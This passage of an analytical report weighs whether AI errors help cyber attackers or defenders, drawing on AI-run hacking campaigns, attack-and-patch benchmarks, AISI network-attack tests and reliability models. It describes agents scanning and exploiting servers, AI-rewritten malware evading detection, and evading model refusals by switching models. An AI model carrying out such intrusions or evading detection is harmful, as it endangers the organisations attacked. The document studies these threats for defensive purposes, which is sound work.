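The agent started with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 servers. Only one ran a version the agent identified as vulnerable, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent decided that Langflow wasn't worth more effort, compared ten other product families and chose n8n, which automates office tasks. A search turned up 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. But the exploit needed a form that anyone could use without logging in, which the agent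 seems to have realized only after rereading the code. Neither the three systems nor the more than 50 others it scanned had such a form, and the record ends there.

Unit 42 counts more than 460 targets in total, including those the hacker tried by hand. The hacker's manual attempts went better than the agent's, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers that hosted programming notebooks. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) mentions only the three organisations as victims. There may also have been more than 14 victims, because the hacker had deleted a list of further targets before Unit 42 arrived. The comparison between hacker and agent isn't quite fair, since they used different vulnerabilities.

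The agent did make one very damaging mistake. When the hacker told it to start a file server, it shared the entire home directory, including target lists, attack tools, keys to AI services and the logs of its own failed attempts. Unit 42 learned of the operation that way.

### What separated the campaigns

Both campaigns used DeepSeek models, though perhaps different versions, so the choice of vulnerability probably explains more of the difference between 440 breaches and none than the model's error rate does. The PaperCut flaws were a few days old and exploitable on hundreds of servers as configured, while the agent's exploits needed settings that its targets didn't have.

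The PaperCut attacker also tested the exploit before using it, and kept correcting the software when it failed. Unit 42's agent downloaded other people's exploits and learned their requirements as it went. It also gave up early, as far as the record shows. If one in a thousand of the 25,209 systems had been open to the attack, about 25 would have been vulnerable, but a sample of 100 would have missed them all about 90 per cent of the time (0.999^100). Unit 42 calls the margin of failure "narrow", which may be right, but nobody knows whether those 25 systems existed.

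AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a third campaign, by a Russian-speaking criminal or small group. In January and February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries by trying common passwords rather than exploiting a vulnerability. Once inside, the attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest methods. The attacker's own notes list patched services, closed ports, and exploits for the wrong version of an operating system. AWS says the attacker couldn't repair a failed exploit or improvise, and moved on to easier victims.

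Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several other campaigns. The counts are rough, and each investigator decides what to call a target.

| Campaign | Targets | Breached |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | about 30 | "a handful" |
| French-speaking activist attacking European political groups and media, 2026 | 42 | at least 14 |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students, 2026 | about 50 | at least 3 |
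| Unit 42's agent, n8n systems only, May 2026 | about 100 sampled | 0 |
| PaperCut, August–September 2026 | 517 in the first full run | 440 in the end |

The rate in the PaperCut row would be much lower if the denominator were the attacker's longest list. That list had 4,107 addresses, and 440 is only 11 per cent of that.

Anthropic also describes an attacker who targeted about thirty AI companies in four days, adapting one successful method slightly for each. But the attacker really wanted access to a single target, an unreleased Claude model, and tried more than a dozen different ways to reach it, all of which failed.

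Some attackers avoid mistakes that would expose them. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software. If any did, the agents rewrote the software until none did, and only then put it into use. The group stole email from at least eight organisations. Hutchins and colleagues argued in 2011 that intruders have to reuse tools because new ones are expensive, but this group's method greatly weakens that constraint.

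Errors do slow attackers down. Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied logs that attackers had left on their machines and concluded that skill largely determines how much they get out of AI. Beginners could make tools that more or less worked but couldn't improve them. One operator who knew a lot about email but little about programming had an AI build a system for sending bulk mail. Such a system has to run reliably every day, but in the period the logs cover, the signatures meant to prove where messages came from never worked, and Gmail began to limit deliveries. The AI spent a substantial share of the sessions repairing problems that its earlier changes had caused.

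### Do attackers need more vulnerabilities?

If attackers had been short of vulnerabilities, AI tools that find thousands of them should by now have led to many more attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) looked for evidence of this. Attackers were known to have used 14 of 1,061 published vulnerabilities found with AI's help, or 1.3 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent of all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026.

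The two percentages measure slightly different things. The first tracks a fixed group of flaws, while the second is the 495 flaws attackers first used in those six months, some of them years old, divided by the number published in the same period. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could easily be anywhere between 0.7 and 2.2 per cent. Still, there is no sign that attackers prefer flaws found by AI.

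The overall share has been falling over the longer run. It was 2.7 per cent in late 2023 and, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), 1.9 per cent in the first half of 2025. It fell because the number of published flaws grew much faster than the number exploited. In the first half of 2026, published flaws rose by 45 per cent over the previous six months, while newly exploited ones rose by 10 per cent. Attackers used about 200 of the new flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as the comparable figures for 2025 (194) and 2024 (196).

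This suggests that most attackers already had more vulnerabilities than they could use. The campaigns support this. The firewall attacker needed only weak passwords, the PaperCut attacker worked from the software maker's warning, and Unit 42's agent could choose from public exploits. In each case, the difficult part was then finding systems where the attack worked or making use of the ones already breached.

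Working exploits may be scarcer than flaws. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025, and much of the growth came from AI-written code, some of which didn't work. The Zhuhai hacker had downloaded one exploit that contained only placeholder values in place of its working parts, and never ran it. Bad code wastes defenders' time too, since they also study public exploits to decide what to patch first.

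But discovery may still matter, for several reasons. Evidence of exploitation appeared a median of 80 days after publication, so many flaws from the spring of 2026 could still join the list. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of the number of victims, since two flaws were enough for 440 breaches in the PaperCut campaign. And the 1,061 flaws include only those that somebody reported and published, so a flaw that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret won't appear in the data as an AI discovery. The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's account had agents searching security and network products around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

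Finding new flaws probably matters most to attackers with a specific target. A criminal can use any of many known flaws, but a spy needs one that works on the software a particular ministry uses. Attackers were already using about 23 per cent of the newly exploited flaws, or some 116, by the day they were published. Those who found these flaws first had an advantage.

Garrity thinks that giving defenders better models will help them more than it helps attackers. He notes that Anthropic had by then announced 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, of which 126 had led to published vulnerabilities, and that attackers had used one of those. The meaningful rate is one in 126, or 0.8 per cent, because attackers are unlikely to use flaws that have not been published.

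### Campaigns that nobody hears about

Investigators learned most of these details because the attackers were careless. The PaperCut operators, the firewall attacker and Unit 42's agent all left files where anyone could read them, and Talos says it obtained its logs because "actors make mistakes". If one campaign in five were careless, and investigators discovered half of the careless campaigns but only one in twenty of the careful ones, they would hear about 14 out of 100 campaigns. Ten of those 14 would be careless, so the public record would make attackers look far more error-prone than they are.

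For the same reason, nobody can use these cases to estimate how often an AI's mistake exposes an attacker. Operators end up in a report when their agent makes a mistake such as sharing the wrong directory, so the reports leave out operators whose agents made no such mistake.

AI companies have a different but also partial view of attackers. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and would have seen nothing of the PaperCut attacker's work with a DeepSeek model. In another study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking, a sample that leaves out everyone it failed to catch. Anthropic says the cases in its account of the 2026 campaigns "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. Selecting those cases probably makes attackers look more capable than average, which works against the bias towards careless ones, but nobody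 knows which effect is larger.

Like VulnCheck, the other investigators have something to sell. Unit 42 lists its employer's products after its findings, and GreyNoise's account includes an invitation to sign up. Anthropic first announced that the model in the 2025 campaign had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. A critic quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* thought such tools probably lower attackers' labour costs without changing "the rules of the 'game'".

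None of the investigators could compare the attackers with similar ones who had no AI, and criminals broke into PaperCut servers before 2026 too. The basic facts of the latest PaperCut campaign are fairly well established, because GreyNoise found the server through its sensors and Blackpoint found the same one through an attack it had stopped. But only GreyNoise published a full count of the victims.

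## What happens when AI attack and defence are measured side by side?

In an experiment, researchers can give the attacker and the defender the same model and count both sides' failures. *Cybersecurity AI* describes 23 such experiments, run as matches on Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking. In each match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team ran two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, one to protect its own computer and one to break into the other team's. A match lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points if its computer's services stopped working.

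| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Patching was significantly more common than breaking in, but neither of the two stricter measures of defence differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3 per cent. The paper concludes that these results challenge the claim that AI gives attackers an advantage.

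The fall from 54.3 to 15.2 per cent supports the opposite conclusion, because it shows how much harder defence is when it must be reliable. Most of the fall came from downtime, as 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw failed to keep their service fully available. The defending agents often changed settings that had nothing wrong with them, such as those for remote login, whereas an attacking agent that tried something useless lost only time.

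### Who kept intruders out

The strictest measure requires a patch, so a team that kept its service running and let nobody in still fails if it patched nothing. The match-by-match results include 11 such teams. Adding them to the seven that passed gives 18 of 46 teams, or 39 per cent, that ended the match with no intruder and no downtime.

It is hard to tell how much the defending agents contributed to this, because no match ran without a defender to show how many computers would have stayed safe anyway. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 computers whose defenders had patched something (32 per cent) and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing (24 per cent). That difference could easily be chance. Obvious flaws are also easier for both sides to find, and some intruders may have got in before the patch. 7 of the 21 teams that patched nothing had downtime, so patches can't explain all the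 downtime.

### One match is one try

With only 46 results, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two sides were equal. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the attackers' lead over the strictest kind of defence runs from about −4 to 30 percentage points. The results also contain less information than 46 independent trials would, because the two teams in a match faced the same flaws, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both teams patched something or neither did.

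The matches also didn't let attackers start again. If each attempt had an independent 28.3 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one break-in 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.717^10). Real attempts would do worse, because some computers were harder to break into than others. At least one of the two attackers succeeded in 9 of the 23 matches, or 39 per cent, compared with the 49 per cent expected from independent attempts. A second attacker still raised the chance of a break-in from 28.3 to 39 per cent, and trying again was cheap. The models cost about $4.50 per team in each match, so each break-in would have cost about $16 even if the attacking agents had used all of that.

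Other conditions favoured the defenders, who began with full administrator access to their computers, while the attackers had only an address. The attacking agents also struggled with a common tool for controlling a computer after a break-in, and people had to suggest alternatives. Claude Sonnet 4 is now well over a year old. Two of the paper's seven authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt that software.

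The paper acknowledges that its results may not apply to organisations that patch slowly, but they do show that mistakes also hurt attackers when they have one try and 15 minutes. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), from the same company, describes similar matches, lasting 20 minutes, between different models on ten computers. The attackers again had very little success.

### The same flaws from both sides

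Another way to compare the two roles is to ask an agent to exploit a flaw and, separately, to patch it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) did this with 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. One flaw, much like the missing check at the dental clinic, let a customer delete another customer's project because the software didn't check who owned it. To exploit it, an agent had to delete somebody else's project. One successful patch added a single condition to the command that deletes projects.

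*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) used 209 published memory-safety flaws. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used past thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money.

| Test | AI system | Exploit score | Patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, up to three attempts | Codex with o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
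| BountyBench, up to three attempts | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| BountyBench, up to three attempts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the researchers' own software | 67.5% | 60% |
| Heldt and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 96% | 85% |
| Heldt and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 57% |
| Heldt and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 84% |
| CyberChainBench | Best result for each task | 43.7% | 23.4% |

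Several features of BountyBench helped defenders achieve the strong results in the first two rows. An agent succeeded if any of its three attempts passed the researchers' hidden tests, but a programmer with three different patches doesn't have those tests to choose between them. Codex with o3 also refused to cooperate 14.1 per cent of the time, and a criminal could avoid most refusals by choosing another model. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the code-editing tools in Codex and Claude Code help more with patches than with exploits.

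The agents also knew which flaw to exploit or patch. When they had to find one themselves and prove it with a working exploit, the best agent, Codex with o3, succeeded in only 12.5 per cent of tasks. If it could then patch 90 per cent of what it found, it would repair about 11 per cent of the flaws without help, close to its success rate as an attacker. In 2025, finding flaws limited both sides far more than exploiting or patching them did. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that the developers of EVMBench, another test on smart contracts, reached the same conclusion.

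Heldt and colleagues' test on published flaws counted a patch as successful if it built and stopped the exploit, even if it broke the program's normal functions, so the patch scores are probably too high. Even so, two of the three systems were better at attacking than patching. The gap was especially wide for Claude Opus 4.7 on use-after-free flaws, where it exploited all 20 and patched 11. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at patching, but that difference could be due to chance.

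Models may remember published flaws from their training, so the researchers also used five programs whose flaws had no public description or fix. Here a repair did have to keep the software working. Repair scores were higher on two of the programs. Attack scores were higher on the other three, and on two of those no repair scored above zero. The results also differed by model, with Claude Opus 5 averaging 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaging 0.13 for attack and 0.23 for repair. The two scores measure different things, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of advantage. But a test with one model and a few programs could clearly have favoured either attack or repair.

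Heldt and colleagues then checked how well the defences lasted. In 92 of the 524 tests where the original exploit no longer worked (18 per cent), another exploit still did. Some of these tests took place before the defender had finished its work. In a separate series, the defender changed the code and the attacker then responded. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds.

That last figure does not prove that AI repairs are worthless. A repair that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker, and the researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to know what had happened. The attacker could also read each patch, as it could with open-source software, and the rounds continued earlier sessions instead of starting afresh. The 18 per cent is a better guide to how often a flaw remains after the first exploit stops working.

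### Success over several attempts

AISI publishes how often models finish a whole attack. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, which means many of the failed attempts also got far.

GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, according to Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The last two columns below show what three independent attempts would give at those rates.

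| Model | Finished, out of 10 attempts | At least one success in 3 | Success in all 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 49% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 66% | 3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 94% | 22% |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. A model that succeeds three times in ten could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of shorter expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The two models were therefore about equally good at the time.

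The newer Mythos also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The same model finished it half as often as The Last Ones, which has far more steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how hard an attack is. Neither simulation shows how an AI defender would have done on the same network.

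*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent for defence. It tests whether agents can find and repair flaws. The researchers put new flaws into 250 real programs and told agents what an attacker might want, but not what was wrong or where. An attempt passed only if it blocked the researchers' exploits and kept the program's functions working. Each agent tried every task four times.

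| Model | Passed on a single attempt | Passed at least once in 4 | Passed all 4 times | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 36.8% | $0.04 |

The second column is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that this is harder for a repair than for an attack. A programmer who picks one of Claude Opus 5.5's four repairs at random will get a good one 67 per cent of the time. That would rise to 79 per cent if the programmer had a perfect way to check the repairs.

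A good check would help even more with the cheapest model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could make 46 attempts for the price of one by Claude Opus 5.5, and with four attempts it solved slightly more tasks than GPT-6 Astra. Combining models would help too. Claude Opus 5.5 and two other leading models together solved 226 of the 250 tasks at least once, while Claude Opus 5.5 alone solved 198. So a defender with reliable tests could use cheap, error-prone models much as an attacker does.

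The CWE-bench results are only loosely comparable with AISI's, because AISI's test covers a long attack on a network and CWE-bench covers repairs to single programs. Even a successful repair in CWE-bench removes only the flaws the researchers planted, and the program may have others.

### What experts expected

Potter and colleagues (2025) compared attack and defence before most of these results existed, by reviewing research, testing agents and surveying experts. They concluded that AI had become more capable in attack than in defence. The agents they tested were poor at changing their plans as they worked and at using specialised security tools, which the researchers consider particularly important for defence. They also found no research on using AI to install patches across an organisation, a step where hospitals and other slow defenders lose much time.

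For the survey, they asked researchers and practitioners in AI and security who would benefit more from AI, on a scale from 0 (only attackers) to 100 (only defenders):

| Period | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Next 2 years | 34.2 |
| Next 5 years | 43.6 |
| Next 10 years | 49.8 |

On average, the experts expected attackers to gain more at first and the two sides to be about level after ten years. But they disagreed widely, and about 29 per cent thought defenders would gain more even in the first two years. One of them argued that AI could automate simple precautions, such as filtering phishing emails and installing known patches, and so stop the easy attacks that make up most of the total.

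The experts also rated how well AI already worked, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave it 3.2 for attacking computer systems and 2.7 for defending them. The gap was wider for attacks on people, such as phishing and impersonation, where they gave it 3.7 for attack and 2.4 for defence.

The experts' most common explanation for the attackers' lead was the defender's dilemma. The survey therefore shows that experts find the argument convincing, but it isn't separate evidence that the argument is right. Some of the forecasts also became outdated quickly. On average, the experts thought AI was a little over two years from carrying out various attacks on computer systems by itself, but Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in the spring of 2026.

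### A fair test

A fair comparison would allow repeated attempts, count what each one costs, and penalise attackers for being noticed and defenders for breaking the service. None of these studies did all four:

| Study | Repeated attempts | Cost of an attempt | Penalty for being noticed | Penalty for breaking the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cybersecurity AI* | No | Reported for both roles together | No | Yes |
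| BountyBench | Up to three | Reported | No | Yes |
| Heldt and colleagues, attacks after a repair | Yes | Not compared | No | Yes |
| AISI's simulated networks | About ten | Limited by a budget | No | Does not apply |
| CWE-bench (defence only) | Four | Reported | Does not apply | Yes |

Adding the missing penalty for being noticed could greatly change the result. The attackers in *Cybersecurity AI* got in 28.3 per cent of the time. If their attempts were independent, ten attempts without a penalty would give them a 96 per cent chance of getting in at least once. If defenders caught one in five failed attempts and each catch ended the campaign, that chance would fall to 66 per cent. If they caught half, it would fall to 44 per cent. A test could measure this effect by putting ordinary detection software and an AI defender on AISI's network and ending an attempt when the defender correctly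 locks the intruder out. Wrongly locking out an employee should count against the defender.

A test that penalises breaking the service needs simulated customers and employees who use it throughout, because a health check may miss a function that has stopped working. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that existing patching tests include too few checks of normal use. These tests also don't cover finding flaws across a whole project and working out their causes.

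A test of AI attack and defence should let both sides learn between attempts. The attacker may try a different method after a failure, and the defender should keep its patches and records. New exploits should then test whether the patches hold. Some runs should leave out the AI defender to show how much it contributes. Both sides should also have the same budget, since comparing ten $2 attempts with one $20 attempt is fairer than comparing one of each.

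Even this would measure only whether a model is better at attack or defence. To find out whether its errors hurt defenders more, researchers would have to change the error rate and keep everything else the same, for example by replacing some of the model's correct answers with plausible wrong ones in both roles. Suppose this halved the attackers' success rate from 28.3 to about 14 per cent per attempt. With ten attempts and no penalty for failure, their overall chance of success would fall from 96 to 78 per cent, a loss of about a fifth. If defenders caught half of all failed attempts, and being caught ended the attack, that chance would fall from 44 to 25 per cent, a loss of more than two-fifths. The wrong answers would also cause defenders some extra break-ins and outages.

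Comparing break-ins with downtime means judging how much harm each break-in and each hour of downtime does. Researchers should publish the number of break-ins and the hours of downtime separately from any overall score, because an hour of downtime can do far more harm in a hospital than in a dental clinic.

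## Does the attacker's advantage shrink as AI becomes more reliable?

If AI's errors hurt defenders more than attackers, defenders should gain the most as those errors become rarer. They may have to wait, though, because a model usually learns to do a task some of the time before it can do it every time. Occasional success already helps an attacker who can retry, but a defender often needs the model to succeed every time.

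*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Each of the five got at least one variant right in every family, but they got all four right in only 85.8 per cent of families on average. Most of that drop is expected, since four independent tries with a 97 per cent chance of success each would all succeed 89 per cent of the time.

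Weaker models did nearly as well as stronger ones when one right answer in four was enough. Across 12 of the models, scores on that measure ranged only from 98.5 to 100 per cent, but they ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent when all four answers had to be right. On easy questions, then, a better model helps somebody who can't retry far more than somebody who can.

These weren't security tasks, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from visual perception, which matters less for code and logs. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the models are probably more consistent on ordinary, easy questions.

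On hard tasks, improvement helps the attacker first. If each try succeeds with probability p, the gap between succeeding at least once in k tries and succeeding every time is

1 − (1 − p)^k − p^k

Suppose an AI has probability p of being right on each of ten tries. The gap between an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once and a defender's chance of making no mistakes is 10 percentage points when p is 1 per cent, 65 points at 10 per cent and almost 100 points at 50 per cent. It then shrinks to 65 points at 90 per cent and 10 points at 99 per cent. The more cases a defender has to handle, the more reliable the AI must be before the gap closes. Over a thousand cases, an AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time still has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake.

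*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents' reliability has improved more slowly than their accuracy. It suggests that developers may have to work on reliability directly, because more capable models won't necessarily be more reliable.

### How long defenders wait

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers a rough way to estimate the wait. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates each model by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model should succeed half the time on tasks as long as its 50 per cent time horizon, and four times in five on tasks as long as its 80 per cent horizon. METR's estimates for four models are:

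| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

In February 2025, someone willing to accept a 50% success rate could give Claude 3.7 Sonnet an hour-long task. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 became the first of these four models to complete such a task 80% of the time.

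The pace of progress suggests a similar wait. METR estimated in January 2026 that its time horizons had been doubling about every 4.3 months since 2023. At that rate, if the 50 per cent horizon is six times the 80 per cent one, the 80 per cent horizon would take about 11 months to reach the current 50 per cent horizon.

Many defensive jobs need a success rate far above 80 per cent. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But METR does fit a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. If raising the odds from 1:1 (50 per cent) to 4:1 (80 per cent) means tasks one-sixth as long, raising them to 99:1 (99 per cent) means tasks about 1/380 as long. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would then have a 99 per cent horizon of two and a half minutes, and at that doubling time defenders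 would be about three years behind.

That is a long extrapolation, and it may overstate the wait. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that can be trusted with two-minute tasks may therefore be nearly ready for half-hour ones. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the ones it measures. If that is right, defenders will reach each level of ability that attackers do, but later.

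Retries don't help with every failure, either. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who could retry would eventually complete about two-thirds of such tasks, while a defender who needed success every time could count on about one-third. As models improve, they sometimes complete tasks that they never completed before, which helps attackers. Defenders benefit when models go from completing a task sometimes to completing it every time.

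Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. But some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would lower their figures. Messy work is a particular problem for defenders, because they have to protect the systems they have, whereas many attackers can look for simpler targets.

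AI's reliability also depends on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs AI models. If security work is similar, AI may be able to reliably monitor systems before it can reliably repair them.

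### When both sides search harder

In Anderson's example, Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy but probably doesn't know the one bug that Paddy finds. Suppose AI multiplies both sides' testing by M. After a year, the average number of bugs that Paddy knows and Brian doesn't is

N(1 − e^(−aM))e^(−bM)

N is the number of bugs, one million. Without AI, Paddy would come across any given bug 0.000001 times a year on average (a), and Brian 0.01 times (b). The part in brackets is the chance that Paddy finds a given bug, and the last factor is the chance that Brian misses it.

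When M is 1, Paddy has about 1 bug that Brian doesn't know. When M is 100, Paddy finds about 100 bugs and Brian misses 37 per cent of them, so Paddy has 37 that Brian doesn't know. When M is 1,000, Paddy finds about 1,000 bugs, but Brian misses fewer than one in 20,000, so Paddy has an average of 0.05 that Brian doesn't know. This number is highest when M is 1/b, or 100.

If the AI misses half the bugs it would otherwise have found, M roughly halves for both sides. This would lower Paddy's number from 37 to 30 if M started at 100, but raise it from 0.05 to 3.4 if M started at 1,000. So as the search becomes more reliable, the improvement helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

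Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reached a similar conclusion in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They used simple models of land invasions and of attacks through software flaws to study what happens when both sides invest more. In both models, extra investment favours the attacker when both sides spend little and the defender when both spend a lot. In a land invasion, this might happen because a larger invading force can exploit more gaps while the defender has too few soldiers to cover the border, but no gaps remain once the defender can hold all of it.

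### Bugs that Brian finds but doesn't fix

The calculation assumes that Brian fixes every bug he finds. If he fixes only a share s of them, the number left for Paddy to use is

N(1 − e^(−aM))(1 − s(1 − e^(−bM)))

| Increase in testing (M) | All found bugs fixed | 99% fixed | Half fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 37 | 37 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 10 | 500 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 100 | 5,000 |

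If Brian fixes 99 per cent of the bugs he finds, the number Paddy can use falls to about seven when M is around 600 and then rises again. By then Brian has found almost every bug, so more testing barely helps him, but Paddy keeps finding more of the ones Brian hasn't fixed. Brian would have to fix 99.9 per cent of the bugs he finds to limit Paddy to about one usable bug when M is 1,000. In this model, the share of bugs Brian fixes therefore determines the long-run result.

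AI's errors in patching hurt only Brian, since Paddy never has to write a patch. Shen and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the Codex patches that passed all their checks still left the cause partly unfixed. If Brian's repairs failed at that rate, Paddy would have about 70 usable bugs when M is 1,000. Anthropic knows that maintainers have patched 12 per cent of the flaws it reported. If Brian fixed only that share, Paddy would have about 880.

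### New code and more attackers

The model also leaves out new code. Suppose developers add 10,000 bugs a year and Brian fixes each one as soon as he finds it. Paddy still does one ten-thousandth as much testing as Brian, so in the long run he finds about one new bug a year before Brian does, whatever M is. But a higher M shortens the time he can use it. Brian would take another 100 years on average to find that bug without AI, but about five weeks with M at 1,000. If users need months to install the fix, they lose much of this benefit.

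Developers can also test code before they release it. With M at 1,000, Brian would find 57 per cent of the new bugs in a month and 92 per cent in three months. If the code is still secret, Paddy can't search it during that time. Open-source projects usually develop in public, so they would have to test each change before publishing it.

Anderson considered only one attacker. If M is 1,000, a thousand attackers who each test as much as Paddy would together find about 29 bugs that Brian missed, even if Brian fixed everything he found. Doubling M again would remove practically all of them. So extra attackers delay the shift towards defence but don't prevent it if repairs keep up.

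Like Anderson's example, the model also ignores any overlap between the two sides' searches, which would help Brian.

### Lohn's levels of improvement

Lohn describes four levels that AI might reach. At the first, the status quo, AI speeds up skilled people but makes too many errors to work alone. At the second, reliable and independent AI, it can work without a person reviewing every important output, so it can operate faster and on a larger scale than people could supervise. At the third, expert AI, it matches the best human specialists, even on rare problems with little data. At the fourth, hard limits, it surpasses every human expert, and only mathematical or physical constraints limit it.

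The second level should help defenders a great deal, because they are the ones who now have to check patches and alerts. Lohn expects AI to reach it sooner on common tasks with plenty of examples and written instructions, and much defensive work is like that. Expert AI could help both sides by giving a small firm a defender as skilled as a large bank's and letting more criminals work like a government's hackers.

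Lohn points out that AI may not reach the same level in everything at once. For example, it could be expert at finding vulnerabilities while still generating unreliable code. That is close to the situation in 2026, when AI finds flaws that people had missed for decades but often writes patches that fail closer checks. In Paddy and Brian's model, this corresponds to a high M and a low s.

Developers could prove mathematically that some software is secure. Even a superhuman attacker could not break such a program directly, and would have to attack an assumption behind the proof, such as that the hardware works properly. But proofs protect only against the attacks they cover, and the attacker who broke into firewalls in early 2026 only had to guess common passwords.

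An AI that rarely fails in ordinary use may still fail against someone looking for its mistakes. Lohn notes that AI models have historically become easier to manipulate as they became more capable, and that an attacker may be able to test billions of attempts on a copy of the model.

Greater reliability also helps attackers who risk detection each time they fail. The earlier formula for succeeding before detection illustrates this if the intruder's chance of success on each try always equals the defender's chance of catching a failed try. When both are 5 per cent, the intruder completes five steps unnoticed 4 per cent of the time. This rises to 13 per cent when both are 50 per cent, and to 62 per cent when both are 90 per cent, because an intruder who rarely fails gives the defender few failures to catch. Defenders would do better if they could also detect successful steps.

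### Who gets better AI first

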